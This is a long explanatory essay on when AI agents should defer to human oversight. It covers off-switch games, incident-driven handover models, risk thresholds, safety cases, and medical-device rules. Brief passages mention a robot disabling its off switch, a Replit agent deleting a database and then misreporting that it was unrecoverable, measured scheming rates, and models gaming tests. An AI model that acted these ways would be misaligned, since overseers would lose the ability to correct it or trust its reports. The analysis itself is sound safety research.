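Here π′ measures how strongly the person's approval depends on the real value of the action, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the quality of the person's judgement. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to people who make any pattern of errors.

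Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that overconfidence makes a machine hard to correct, but that designers who make a machine too uncertain will make it ineffective. In their game, the person is the robot's only source of information about what is good. They point out that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the off switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

The result also assumes that asking is free. In the example, waiting gains $50, so a review that cost $60 would more than cancel the gain. And it assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which version the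 deletion code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. So an assistant that shares the person's goals does better by sometimes acting without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational. It has no need to do this if it can pass on everything it has observed, because the person can then safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information, or adding a limited channel for messages, led the assistant to defer less.

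These results are about idealised agents and don't establish that any existing AI model reasons this way. They do show that good intentions and uncertainty are not enough to make a machine defer whenever people would want it to, which is another reason for people, rather than the machine, to decide when it must ask them.

### When one incident makes the next more likely

The worked example treats the chance of harm as fixed until the evidence about it changes, but an agent's errors can also make later errors more likely. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the output of that edit then misleads it further. Suppose the shop's agent normally makes a bad change once in 5,000, below the threshold for review. After an incident, the chance rises tenfold, and the excess over the normal rate halves every 20 changes. The engineer should check roughly the next 67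 changes and then step back.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this kind of back-and-forth. Control passes between a mode in which an AI agent works autonomously and a more expensive one in which a person directs the work with AI help and chooses how much effort to spend on checking. Incidents are of two types: false beliefs about the project and invalid actions. They follow a Hawkes process, a statistical model, also used for financial trading and cyberattacks, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. In the simulations, the rate for each type is

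incident rate = baseline + (1 − checking effort) × influence of past incidents

Checking can therefore stop errors from spreading, but even full effort does not remove the baseline errors. The controller weighs the quality of the project against operating costs, checking, instability and each handover.

Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help to predict new ones, using records of real coding agents from a dataset called AgentLogs. In one session, an agent tried to read a script from the wrong location and about three minutes later wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. They fitted their model to 85 sessions and tested it on 78 others, which contained 52 incidents. Their model predicted the timing and type of incidents better than a model with the same background information but no incident history. The improvement was 15.3 nats (units of log-likelihood), with a 90%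 interval from 6.1 to 25.2, or about a third more likelihood per incident.

They also analysed 950 runs of ODCV-Bench, a set of tasks in which an agent's objectives conflict with its constraints. The runs contained 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. Incident history improved prediction by 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions (interval 1.9 to 7.0).

This is reasonable evidence that errors cluster, but the AgentLogs result rests on few cases. Only 23 of the 52 incidents followed an earlier one in the same session, and in an earlier analysis with 26 test sessions the 95% interval included zero. Errors could also cluster because a difficult task produces several of them without any one causing the next. In that case, a person would still have reason to take over after the first error, but checking would do less to prevent later errors than it does in the model. Neither dataset measures how much checking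 helps.

The rest of the evidence comes from simulations. Yan and colleagues trained a controller by trial and error to decide when to switch control between the AI and a person, using a record of recent incidents. Higher scores are better, and all are negative because penalties outweigh rewards. When the AI started in control, the controller scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. When the person started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the person in charge. A similar controller without the detailed incident record did worse in both cases, and when the person started in control, it did worse than never switching. The record did not help two other learning methods, so its benefit depends partly on how the controller is trained.

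The amount of human control varied widely with the model's assumptions. For runs that began under AI control, the person was in charge 0.9% of the time when past incidents had half their normal influence, 46% at the normal level and 74% at one and a half times that level. When the fixed cost of human control rose from 75% to 125% of its normal level, the time the person was in charge fell from 76% to 14%, and the average number of incidents per run rose from 5.1 to 6.2. A company that optimises such a model will accept more incidents when supervision is expensive, even if the AI is no safer.

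The model also assumes that the supervisor sees incidents promptly. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that with delays, incidents could accumulate before anyone takes over, which may make continuous supervision more valuable. The assumption is plausible for a failed command, but not for a wrong prescription or an agent that misreports what it did. Yan and colleagues cite a case from July 2025 in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database and then wrongly reported that nobody could recover the data. The model does not cover emergency stops either. The controller sets the probability of a handover in each period, not the exact moment, so critical incidents need a separate, immediate override.

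### Should a number decide?

All of these calculations need estimates of probability and loss, which are hard to make for the gravest risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether companies and regulators should nevertheless set numerical limits on the risk from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Other industries have such limits. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

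Perhaps the best argument for a numerical risk limit is that people can set it in advance, before a company has spent heavily on a model and has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable. A limit also applies to harm itself, whereas a model's abilities are only a proxy for harm. Regulators can use it to compare dangers as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons on one scale, and companies can choose the cheapest way to meet it.

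The main argument against a strict limit is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and knowledge is divided, since companies understand their models while governments have the intelligence about potential attackers. People who can't change the limit may also be tempted to change the estimate instead. The shop could end review by lowering the estimate from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 3,000, and with so little data an outsider could hardly prove the lower figure wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates, or that companies could use outside assessors and have each of them assess only one step in the chain that leads to harm.

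Agreeing on the limit is also difficult. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some of that range reflects different attitudes to large disasters. The Dutch nuclear limit falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold, so it allows fewer expected deaths from large accidents than from small ones. The expected-loss rule treats one accident with 1,000 deaths the same as 1,000 accidents with one death each, unless someone gives the large accident extra weight.

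Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, numerical risk limits should inform decisions without determining them. They recommend using the limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. A company would work out the level of capability at which a model would raise the risk above the limit, and set the threshold there. This is a sensible compromise, but it loses some of the main advantage of a fixed number, because a company under commercial pressure can still decide that other considerations matter more than the limit.

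When even the rough size of a probability is unknown, some people prefer precaution to calculation. Suppose the chance of a bad change could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The expected loss per change is then between $0.20 and $200, a range that includes the $60 cost of review. An average over that range would depend on the chosen prior. Supporters of precaution argue that people should instead guard against the worse end of the range, at least when the harm would be severe and irreversible and the rule can be relaxed later. Koessler and colleagues likewise recommend a larger safety margin (the distance kept from the limit to allow for measurement error) for more consequential and irreversible harm.

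Critics reply that caution can also harm people. Koessler and colleagues note the complaint that requiring companies to keep reducing risk leads to harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. The harm can be direct in medicine, where some patients will run out of insulin if the doctor must sign every renewal and the queue grows by two days. Any resulting deaths would be as irreversible as those the agent might cause, and their number may be just as uncertain. A rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome then gives no clear answer, because both choices could be fatal.

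This reply works when the possible harms are of similar size, as they may well be at the medical practice. It is much weaker when a mistake could kill thousands of people and waiting a few months would mainly cost money. It also does little for a company that calls for speed without estimating what would be lost by waiting. The benefits of release are often uncertain too, and anyone who counts lives lost to delay should have to support that number with evidence of the same quality as the evidence for the estimate of harm.

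## How do safety cases treat the doubt that remains?

When nobody can put a reliable number on a risk, engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation write a safety case, which explains why they believe the risk is small enough, and other people check the reasoning for mistakes. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to British nuclear regulation in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators began to set goals instead of checking plants against detailed rules, and the operators, who knew their plants better, had to show how they met those goals. Other British industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

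### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the claim that the risk is below some limit. The evidence is material such as test results and design records. The argument explains why this evidence is enough to support the claim, and the scope gives the conditions under which the argument holds. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. Buhl and colleagues presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces people otherwise. Under that presumption, the doctor in the prescription example would not need to find a fault in the agent to keep signing.

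Suppose the supplier now offers a compromise in which the agent sends renewals to the pharmacy by itself, but a doctor reads each one the same day and can cancel it before the patient collects the drug. The supplier's target is for fewer than one renewal in 10,000 to harm a patient. A small safety case for meeting that target might rest on three claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Where doubt enters |
|---|---|---|
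| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the agent's renewals would be harmful if nobody checked them | Independent pharmacists followed up 3,000 renewals and found none harmful | All 3,000 came from one practice and one version of the model |
| The doctor cancels at least 90% of harmful renewals | Doctors cancelled 36 of 40 faulty renewals that auditors had planted | Forty is a small number, and real faults may be harder to spot |
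| Cancellations reach the pharmacy in time | All 200 test cancellations arrived before collection | The tests took place on quiet weekdays |

The argument is that if at most one renewal in 1,000 is harmful and the doctor stops nine in ten of those, at most one in 10,000 gets through. With the doctor's override, 3,000 renewals without harm seem to be enough, instead of the 30,000 the supplier would otherwise need.

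But the 90% is only an estimate. With four misses in 40, the 95% upper bound on the share of faults that doctors miss is about 21%. At that rate, the bound on harmful renewals rises to about 1 in 4,700, more than twice the limit, and the supplier would need about 6,400 clean renewals to bring it back under the limit. Combining two 95% bounds guarantees only 90% confidence in the result. These calculations also don't account for the possibility that doctors were more alert because they knew about the test.

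Habli and colleagues point out that human oversight has long been a central safeguard in partly automated systems, but they warn that it weakens when staff do not feel safe disagreeing with the machine. A supplier who relies on the override therefore needs evidence about the practice as well as the software. If the practice later halves the doctor's reading time, the second claim is no longer supported, even though the agent has not changed.

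Developers can also attach evidence directly to a claim without arguing that the evidence supports it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise an AI safety case template that does this for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. In the prescription case, the missing step would be a reason to think that planted faults resemble real ones. A good reason to require developers to write out this step is that reviewers can then challenge it much more easily.

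### How small the risk has to be

The objective needs a limit. The best-known British limits are in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. It sets the highest tolerable risk of death at about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It treats a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for both groups.

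Between these levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. British engineers call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The English Court of Appeal gave the phrase its meaning in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*.

For example, suppose a second drug-interaction check would prevent one death every ten years on average, and the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million. The benefit is £200,000 a year. If the check cost £250,000 a year, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but under ALARP the supplier would probably have to buy it. British regulators have not set a single ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so whether the supplier would have to pay a higher price is open to argument.

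ALARP requires people to keep reducing risk after they have met the limit, which gives some protection against a bad estimate, but it does not specify which estimate to compare with the limit. If the best estimate of a patient's risk is 1 in 2 million a year and the upper bound is 1 in 5,000, the system is broadly acceptable by the best estimate but over the limit for the public by the upper bound. A safety case should state which figure the developer used, and why.

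Limits also depend heavily on who bears the risk. NASA required the companies that fly its astronauts to the International Space Station to keep the chance of losing the crew below 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission. For people on the ground, the US Federal Aviation Administration's launch rules (Part 450) limit each person's chance of becoming a casualty to 1 in a million per launch, which is about 3,700 times as strict. Astronauts, unlike people near the flight path, know the danger and choose to fly. Patients whose medical practice adopts a prescription agent are more like the people on the ground, unless someone asks them whether they accept the risk.

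The British nuclear regulator's *Safety Assessment Principles* give two targets for accidents that kill 100 or more people. The yearly chance of such an accident at a site should not exceed 1 in 100,000, and once it is below 1 in 10 million, inspectors need not press for further reductions. Buhl and colleagues use a similar number as an illustration in their sketch of a safety case for a frontier model, where a risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more. By the rule of three, showing from experience alone that the chance is below this threshold would take about 30 million years of operation without an event, so almost all the support for the claim would have to come from arguments about how the system works and what contains it.

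### Defeaters and residual doubts

Assessors call a reason why a claim may be false, or why its support may fail, a defeater. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute built a method around them, called eliminative argumentation, in which confidence grows as people rule defeaters out. They distinguish three kinds, which are easy to see in the claim that the doctor cancels 90% of harmful renewals:

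- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim itself. An audit might find that doctors missed half of the real faults last month.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The doctors might have known which week the auditors would plant the faulty renewals.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. The doctors may really have caught 36 of 40 planted faults, but the planted ones were crude overdoses and the agent's real mistakes are subtle.

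More testing of the same kind helps with none of these. Testing a thousand more crude overdoses would only give a more precise estimate of how often doctors catch them.

In Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed since 2020, assessors examine a case in three ways. First, they judge how strongly the evidence and argument support the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby want the support to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. Assessors can weigh a piece of evidence by comparing how probable it would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. For example, catching 36 of 40 faults is about 4.3 times as likely for doctors who catch 90% of faults as for doctors who catch 80%. This result is therefore moderate evidence against a catch rate of 80% and overwhelming evidence against 50%.

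Next, assessors search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one, including those that turned out to be harmless. This guards against confirmation bias and saves later reviewers from repeating the work. Doubts that nobody has resolved are called residual doubts, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that there will always be some. An assessor may accept a residual doubt if its risk is acceptable or unavoidable, but must do so deliberately and record the judgement in the case.

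So the same doubt can be acceptable for one drug but not for another. Suppose nobody knows whether cancellations arrive in time on busy Fridays. For hay fever tablets, a late cancellation would rarely matter, so the practice could accept the doubt. For warfarin, it could kill someone, so the doctor should keep approving those renewals in advance until the supplier has tested cancellations on busy Fridays. The doubt is then enough to require human intervention, but only for drugs where a late cancellation could be dangerous.

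Judging doubts one by one can miss how small doubts add up. If a case contains 20 independent doubts and each has a 2% chance of making the main claim false, the chance that at least one of them does is about 33%. The risk from each doubt is also often as hard to estimate as the risk the case was meant to bound. Assurance 2.0 is better at making people notice and take responsibility for these judgements than at making the judgements accurate. Indefeasibility is also very hard to achieve for AI models, since a new way of prompting a model can reveal abilities that nobody knew about when they approved it.

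### Tying each unknown to an action

Accepted doubts are easy to forget. Safety engineers already keep hazard logs, in which they list each hazard and who must deal with it. Feakins and colleagues explain that a named risk owner then decides whether to accept what remains or spend more on reducing it. Dykstra's register of residual unknowns does the same for gaps in what people know. Besides its consequence, each entry must identify the claim that the unknown weakens and a person responsible for it. For the prescription agent, it could begin like this:

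| Unknown | Claim it weakens | Owner | Until someone resolves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether doctors catch real faults as often as planted ones | The doctor cancels 90% of harmful renewals | Medical director | A second doctor reads a random tenth of renewals |
| Whether cancellations arrive in time on busy Fridays | Cancellations reach the pharmacy in time | Practice manager | A doctor approves warfarin renewals in advance |
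| How the agent reads poor scans of hospital letters | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 renewals would be harmful | Supplier | These requests go straight to a doctor |

A register differs from a list of caveats because of its last column. Without that column, the practice would admit that it doesn't know how the agent reads bad scans but still let the agent read them.

Dykstra adds that the agent should not control the register, just as it should not write and mark its own tests. Auditors can check whether the register works by deliberately changing something, such as updating a software component or removing a data source, and timing how long the organisation takes to notice that old evidence no longer applies. Dykstra calls this delay invalidation latency. In the prescription practice, an auditor could have the supplier install a new model version on a test copy and see whether and how soon anyone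 restores the doctor's approval. If that takes a month, the promise to return control after an update gives little protection. Dykstra acknowledges that the register can never be complete, because nobody can list an unknown they have not thought of.

### What AI safety cases do with missing evidence

Buhl and colleagues wrote an early proposal for applying safety cases to frontier models. They sketch an inability argument, a case that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The developer sets several red lines for dangerous capabilities and presents tests to show that the model has crossed none of them. Since later users may get more out of the model than the testers did, the sketch includes a safety margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding and for some additional training. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer must write a new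 case.

This is a reasonable way to treat missing evidence about a model that is clearly too weak to be dangerous, but it stops working when the model approaches a red line. Buhl and colleagues expect developers to then argue that their safeguards work or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. They also say nobody yet knows how to make such arguments reliably for much more dangerous systems.

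Habli and colleagues, at the University of York, object that such arguments cover a model in isolation from any particular use. Their BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) places claims about the model within a larger case about the whole system, including the people who oversee it, and covers other values, such as privacy and fairness, alongside safety. In their example, an AI system that recommends treatments for sepsis in intensive care could recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high. Developers can penalise that behaviour in training, but they need clinical knowledge to recognise it as dangerous, so the claims about the model and those about the wider system depend on each other. A model developer's test results could not make up for missing evidence about how doctors use the recommendations. Habli and colleagues follow the established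 principle that a more critical, novel and uncertain system needs a more detailed argument and more detailed evidence. Developers therefore have to do more work when there is more doubt, but the principle sets no threshold for how much is enough.

Feakins and colleagues, who also work at York, go further in their criticism, writing that safety cases for frontier models tend to present a model as safe because the developer could not find a problem with it just before release. Aircraft engineers argue that a plane is safe by pointing to decisions made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, with testing as only one part of the argument. A frontier developer could do something similar by recording what it removed from the training data, how it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, what further guardrails it added because that training is imperfect, and who accepted the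 remaining risk.

Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, which reduced the measured rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A scheming model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Feakins and colleagues treat the remaining scheming as residual risk that the developer may accept. That seems to put too much trust in the measurement. The rate was measured in tests, and models that recognise tests may behave differently elsewhere, so a developer who accepts the residual risk also accepts an unknown amount of residual uncertainty. The paper's example of a safety case leaves many of its key results as "X%". It is a good guide to which evidence a developer should collect, but it does not show that anyone can collect that evidence.

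In September 2026 OpenAI's guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposed requiring structured safety documentation at an earlier stage, as a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and says the complexity of AI models makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

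According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's safety case documents how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it during training, and monitors the run. A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

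Two of the rules treat doubt as grounds for pausing a run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically, even if nobody has shown that the alert was correct. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every relevant run when a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's outputs, for example to train or grade other models, and remove the effects.

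These rules are stronger than a general promise to be careful, but the automatic pause depends on an alert. Bu reports that the monitors must reliably catch known types of misaligned behaviour, so an unfamiliar type might never trigger one. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, although internal oversight bodies can see the safety case and auditors must have enough access to check it.

A dissent report is only useful if employees feel free to dissent. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI said the three had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals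 were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Whichever account is right, someone reviewing an OpenAI safety case would have reason to ask what happened to any of its authors who dissented.

### Nimrod and the search for confirming evidence

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. An inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave reported in 2009 that escaped fuel had probably met a hot air duct. The design flaw that allowed this was decades old. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, and Haddon-Cave considered this the best opportunity to find the flaw.

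The inquiry found that many of those involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for over 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. When BAE Systems presented the work as complete, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The documents recorded these doubts, but the doubts had no consequences and the aircraft kept flying.

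Critics fear the same for AI. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, an online essay, warns that asking people to build an argument for safety may encourage motivated reasoning. Feakins and colleagues report a similar complaint from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. Feakins's team accepts the danger, which safety engineers call "paper safety", but replies that a proper safety case requires collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

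Another answer is that writing a safety case makes people think more clearly. In the same essay, Joshua Clymer, who led some of the early work on AI safety cases, says that the exercise improved his own understanding of how to reduce AI risks. For instance, it draws attention to failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. This helps people who want to find problems, but it is less reassuring when a team wants permission to release a model by a deadline.

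Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, raises the harder objection that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. In Westover's view, auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them for approval, and they would probably approve dangerous models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, likewise finds no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control, and notes that training may have just taught models to do well on the tests.

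Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers usually assure a system for defined conditions and its intended use, leaving aside people who try to abuse it. This approach suits a prescription agent fairly well, but not a general-purpose model, which anyone can use for almost anything and for which deliberate abuse is one of the main dangers.

Westover prefers restrictions that do not depend on judging a safety case, such as barring companies from using a model for AI research until six months after they made it. A fixed delay is harder for companies to argue their way out of, but it restricts safe and dangerous models alike. Westover also concedes that safety cases could hold up development for so long that a rival builds powerful AI first.

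Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence on whether they are, partly because the accidents they are meant to prevent are rare. It would be unfair to blame the method alone for Nimrod, since the people who prepared that case ignored much of what the method requires. But they did so under ordinary pressures of time and money, which are also strong at AI companies.

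How hard it is to stop or delay a system may matter more than the quality of its safety case. The Nimrod was already in service when its safety case was written, so an unconvincing case would have meant grounding RAF aircraft. A prescription agent that still needs a doctor's signature can wait while its supplier answers the open questions. A frontier training run that has already cost a great deal of money is more like the Nimrod, and that is a reason to agree before the run starts on which unresolved doubts will stop it.

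## What do medical-device rules and the EU AI Act require when some risk remains?

Every insulin pump and X-ray scanner carries some risk that its manufacturer could not remove, so medical regulators have long had to decide when patients may use an imperfect device. Manufacturers around the world manage these risks by following ISO 14971, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2019). ISO confirmed the 2019 edition in March 2025, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *ISO 14971:2019*. The standard covers software as well as hardware, so the supplier of the prescription agent could also use it.

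### ISO 14971 step by step

In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, van Vroonhoven, the convener of the group responsible for the standard, divides the process into six steps. First, the manufacturer writes a plan stating what risk it will accept. It has to do this before it knows how the device performs, which makes it harder to adjust the limit to fit the results. Many manufacturers use a chart that plots how often a harm occurs against how severe it is, and marks each combination as negligible, unacceptable or in need of further work. Van Vroonhoven warns that a chart alone is not enough, because the criteria for acceptable risk must also reflect the law and the current state of the art.

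Suppose the supplier decides that at most one renewal in 100,000 may put a patient in hospital. In the second step, it looks for the ways this could happen and estimates how likely each one is. For example, the agent might rely on an outdated kidney test and renew too high a dose. If that happens once in 2,000 renewals, and one in 20 of those patients ends up in hospital, the risk is 1 in 40,000, which is over the limit.

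The third step is to reduce the risk. The supplier could block any renewal if the patient's kidney test is more than a year old. If this made the error five times rarer, the risk would fall to 1 in 200,000. The supplier must check that the block works and that it creates no new danger, such as patients running out of medicine while they wait for a test.

If the block had reduced the risk only to 1 in 80,000 and no further reduction was practicable, the supplier could try to show that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. For example, it might have evidence that the agent prevents more hospital admissions than it causes, because fewer patients miss their medicines. Without such evidence, it would have to change the agent, restrict it to patients with healthy kidneys, or abandon it.

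In the fourth step, the manufacturer considers all the remaining risks together. Forty hazards at 1 in 200,000 each would add up to about 1 in 5,000, which might be unacceptable even though each hazard is within its limit. The last two steps are a review before sale and the collection of evidence during use. If that evidence reveals a new hazard or a higher risk than expected, the manufacturer must reopen its assessment.

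The ISO standard requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the levels. A single limit for all devices would make little sense, since people accept more danger from a device that keeps them alive than from one that removes warts. But a supplier that chose a limit of 1 in 1,000 could follow every step of the standard and still sell a much more dangerous agent than a supplier with a much stricter limit.

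As under ALARP, the supplier can choose whether to compare the limit with its best estimate or with an upper bound. If nobody can estimate a probability, ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to list the possible consequences and judge the risk from those. IEC 62304, a companion standard for medical software, is stricter. Developers deciding how rigorously to build a program must assume that it will fail and consider only how much harm would follow. They therefore can't use doubt about the failure rate to justify careless development, although the assumption doesn't settle whether the finished program is safe enough to use.

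ISO 14971 also doesn't cover the decision to use a device on a particular patient. ISO notes that sometimes only a qualified practitioner who knows the patient can make that decision. When an agent renews prescriptions by itself, no practitioner is involved, so the supplier's assessment has to cover everything the practitioner would have noticed.

### The stricter European wording

Manufacturers that sell in the EU must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017). Annex I requires them to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must then be acceptable.

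The kidney-test block brought the risk to half the supplier's own limit, but under the European wording the supplier must still ask whether it can do more. If a second automatic check would halve the risk again without harming patients, the supplier should add it. If the only remaining option were a new blood test before every renewal, and many patients would go without medicine while they waited, the supplier could reasonably refuse. The Regulation mentions no exception for cost, unlike the British ALARP standard, which lets an operator reject a measure that costs grossly more than it is worth.

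Van Vroonhoven sees no difference in content between ISO 14971 and the Regulation, because the standard already tells manufacturers to build legal requirements into their criteria. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, a set of answers from the British standards body, adds that once a risk is as low as possible by those criteria, more controls may not be necessary. The standard and the Regulation are therefore compatible only if the manufacturer writes "as far as possible" into its criteria. For most devices above low risk, a notified body (an organisation that a government designates to inspect products) checks the manufacturer's work. In practice, the strictness of the rule depends heavily on how much the notified body demands.

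The Regulation also ranks the ways to reduce risk. Manufacturers must first make the design safer, then add protective measures such as alarms, and finally give users warnings and training. A doctor's approval could belong to either of the last two groups. It is a protective measure if the software cannot send a renewal without the doctor's signature, but only a warning if the manual advises the practice to check every renewal. A supplier that could have built in the signature requirement should not be able to rely on the manual instead.

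### How US rules set the doctor's role

The United States has no general rule that a person must be able to override medical AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides this for each device, mainly through the device's intended use, which covers what it is for, which patients it may serve and what the user must do. Software that reports on scans without a radiologist needs much stronger evidence than software that helps a radiologist find tumours, even when both contain the same algorithm.

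In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. It checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

In the trial behind the authorisation, Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system on 819 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. It correctly cleared 90.7% of people without more than mild disease and detected 87.2% of those with it, missing about one in eight. The detection rate was above the 85% target, but its 95% confidence interval extended down to 81.8%, so the true rate could be somewhat below the target. That may still be acceptable, since many people with diabetes never have their eyes examined and the next test can detect a missed case.

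The intended use also determined which patients still needed a specialist. The system was autonomous only for patients and images like those in the evidence. The FDA authorised it for adults with diabetes but not, for example, for people with persistent vision loss or earlier laser treatment of the retina, and advised against testing pregnant women because the disease can progress quickly during pregnancy. If the software couldn't get a usable image, it gave no result and the patient went to a specialist, which happened to about 4% of people in the trial.

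Closed-loop insulin delivery needs a different arrangement because no person could approve every action. In September 2016 the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the background flow of insulin every five minutes, or 288 times a day. The wearer still must enter the carbohydrates in each meal and confirm the larger dose for that meal.

When the 670G detects that its sensor may be unreliable, or has been giving its maximum or minimum dose for too long, it switches to a fixed, cautious rate of insulin for up to 90 minutes. If the problem continues, it returns to manual mode, delivering insulin at a rate the wearer and their doctor chose beforehand. Stopping insulin altogether would be dangerous, because people with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without it. The fallback gives the wearer time to respond, but it depends on the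 pump detecting a problem, and a sensor that gives plausible but false readings might not trigger it.

The FDA also required Medtronic to study the pump in ordinary use after approval. Under its 2019 guidance, the agency may accept more uncertainty before approval if a device meets a serious need that existing treatments do not, especially if the company can collect the missing evidence afterwards. The agency judges how much uncertainty is acceptable in each case.

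**Changes after approval.** A manufacturer may want to retrain an AI device every few months, but the evidence the FDA reviewed describes the old version. Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to agree on a predetermined change control plan with the FDA. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one, and assesses the possible benefits and harms. It may then make those changes without a new application. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

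For the prescription agent, a plan might allow the supplier to retrain the model on new kinds of hospital letters, provided the new version made no more mistakes than the old one on 5,000 test cases. If it failed, the practice would keep the old version. But the change must stay within the device's intended use, so the supplier could not use the plan to remove a required doctor's signature. This limit is sensible because better test results for the agent don't show which mistakes the doctors were catching.

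The doctor's role can also determine whether the FDA regulates a program. Under a 2016 law, software that supports a health professional's decision is not a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its advice and need not rely primarily on that advice. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to give developers more freedom, including for software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

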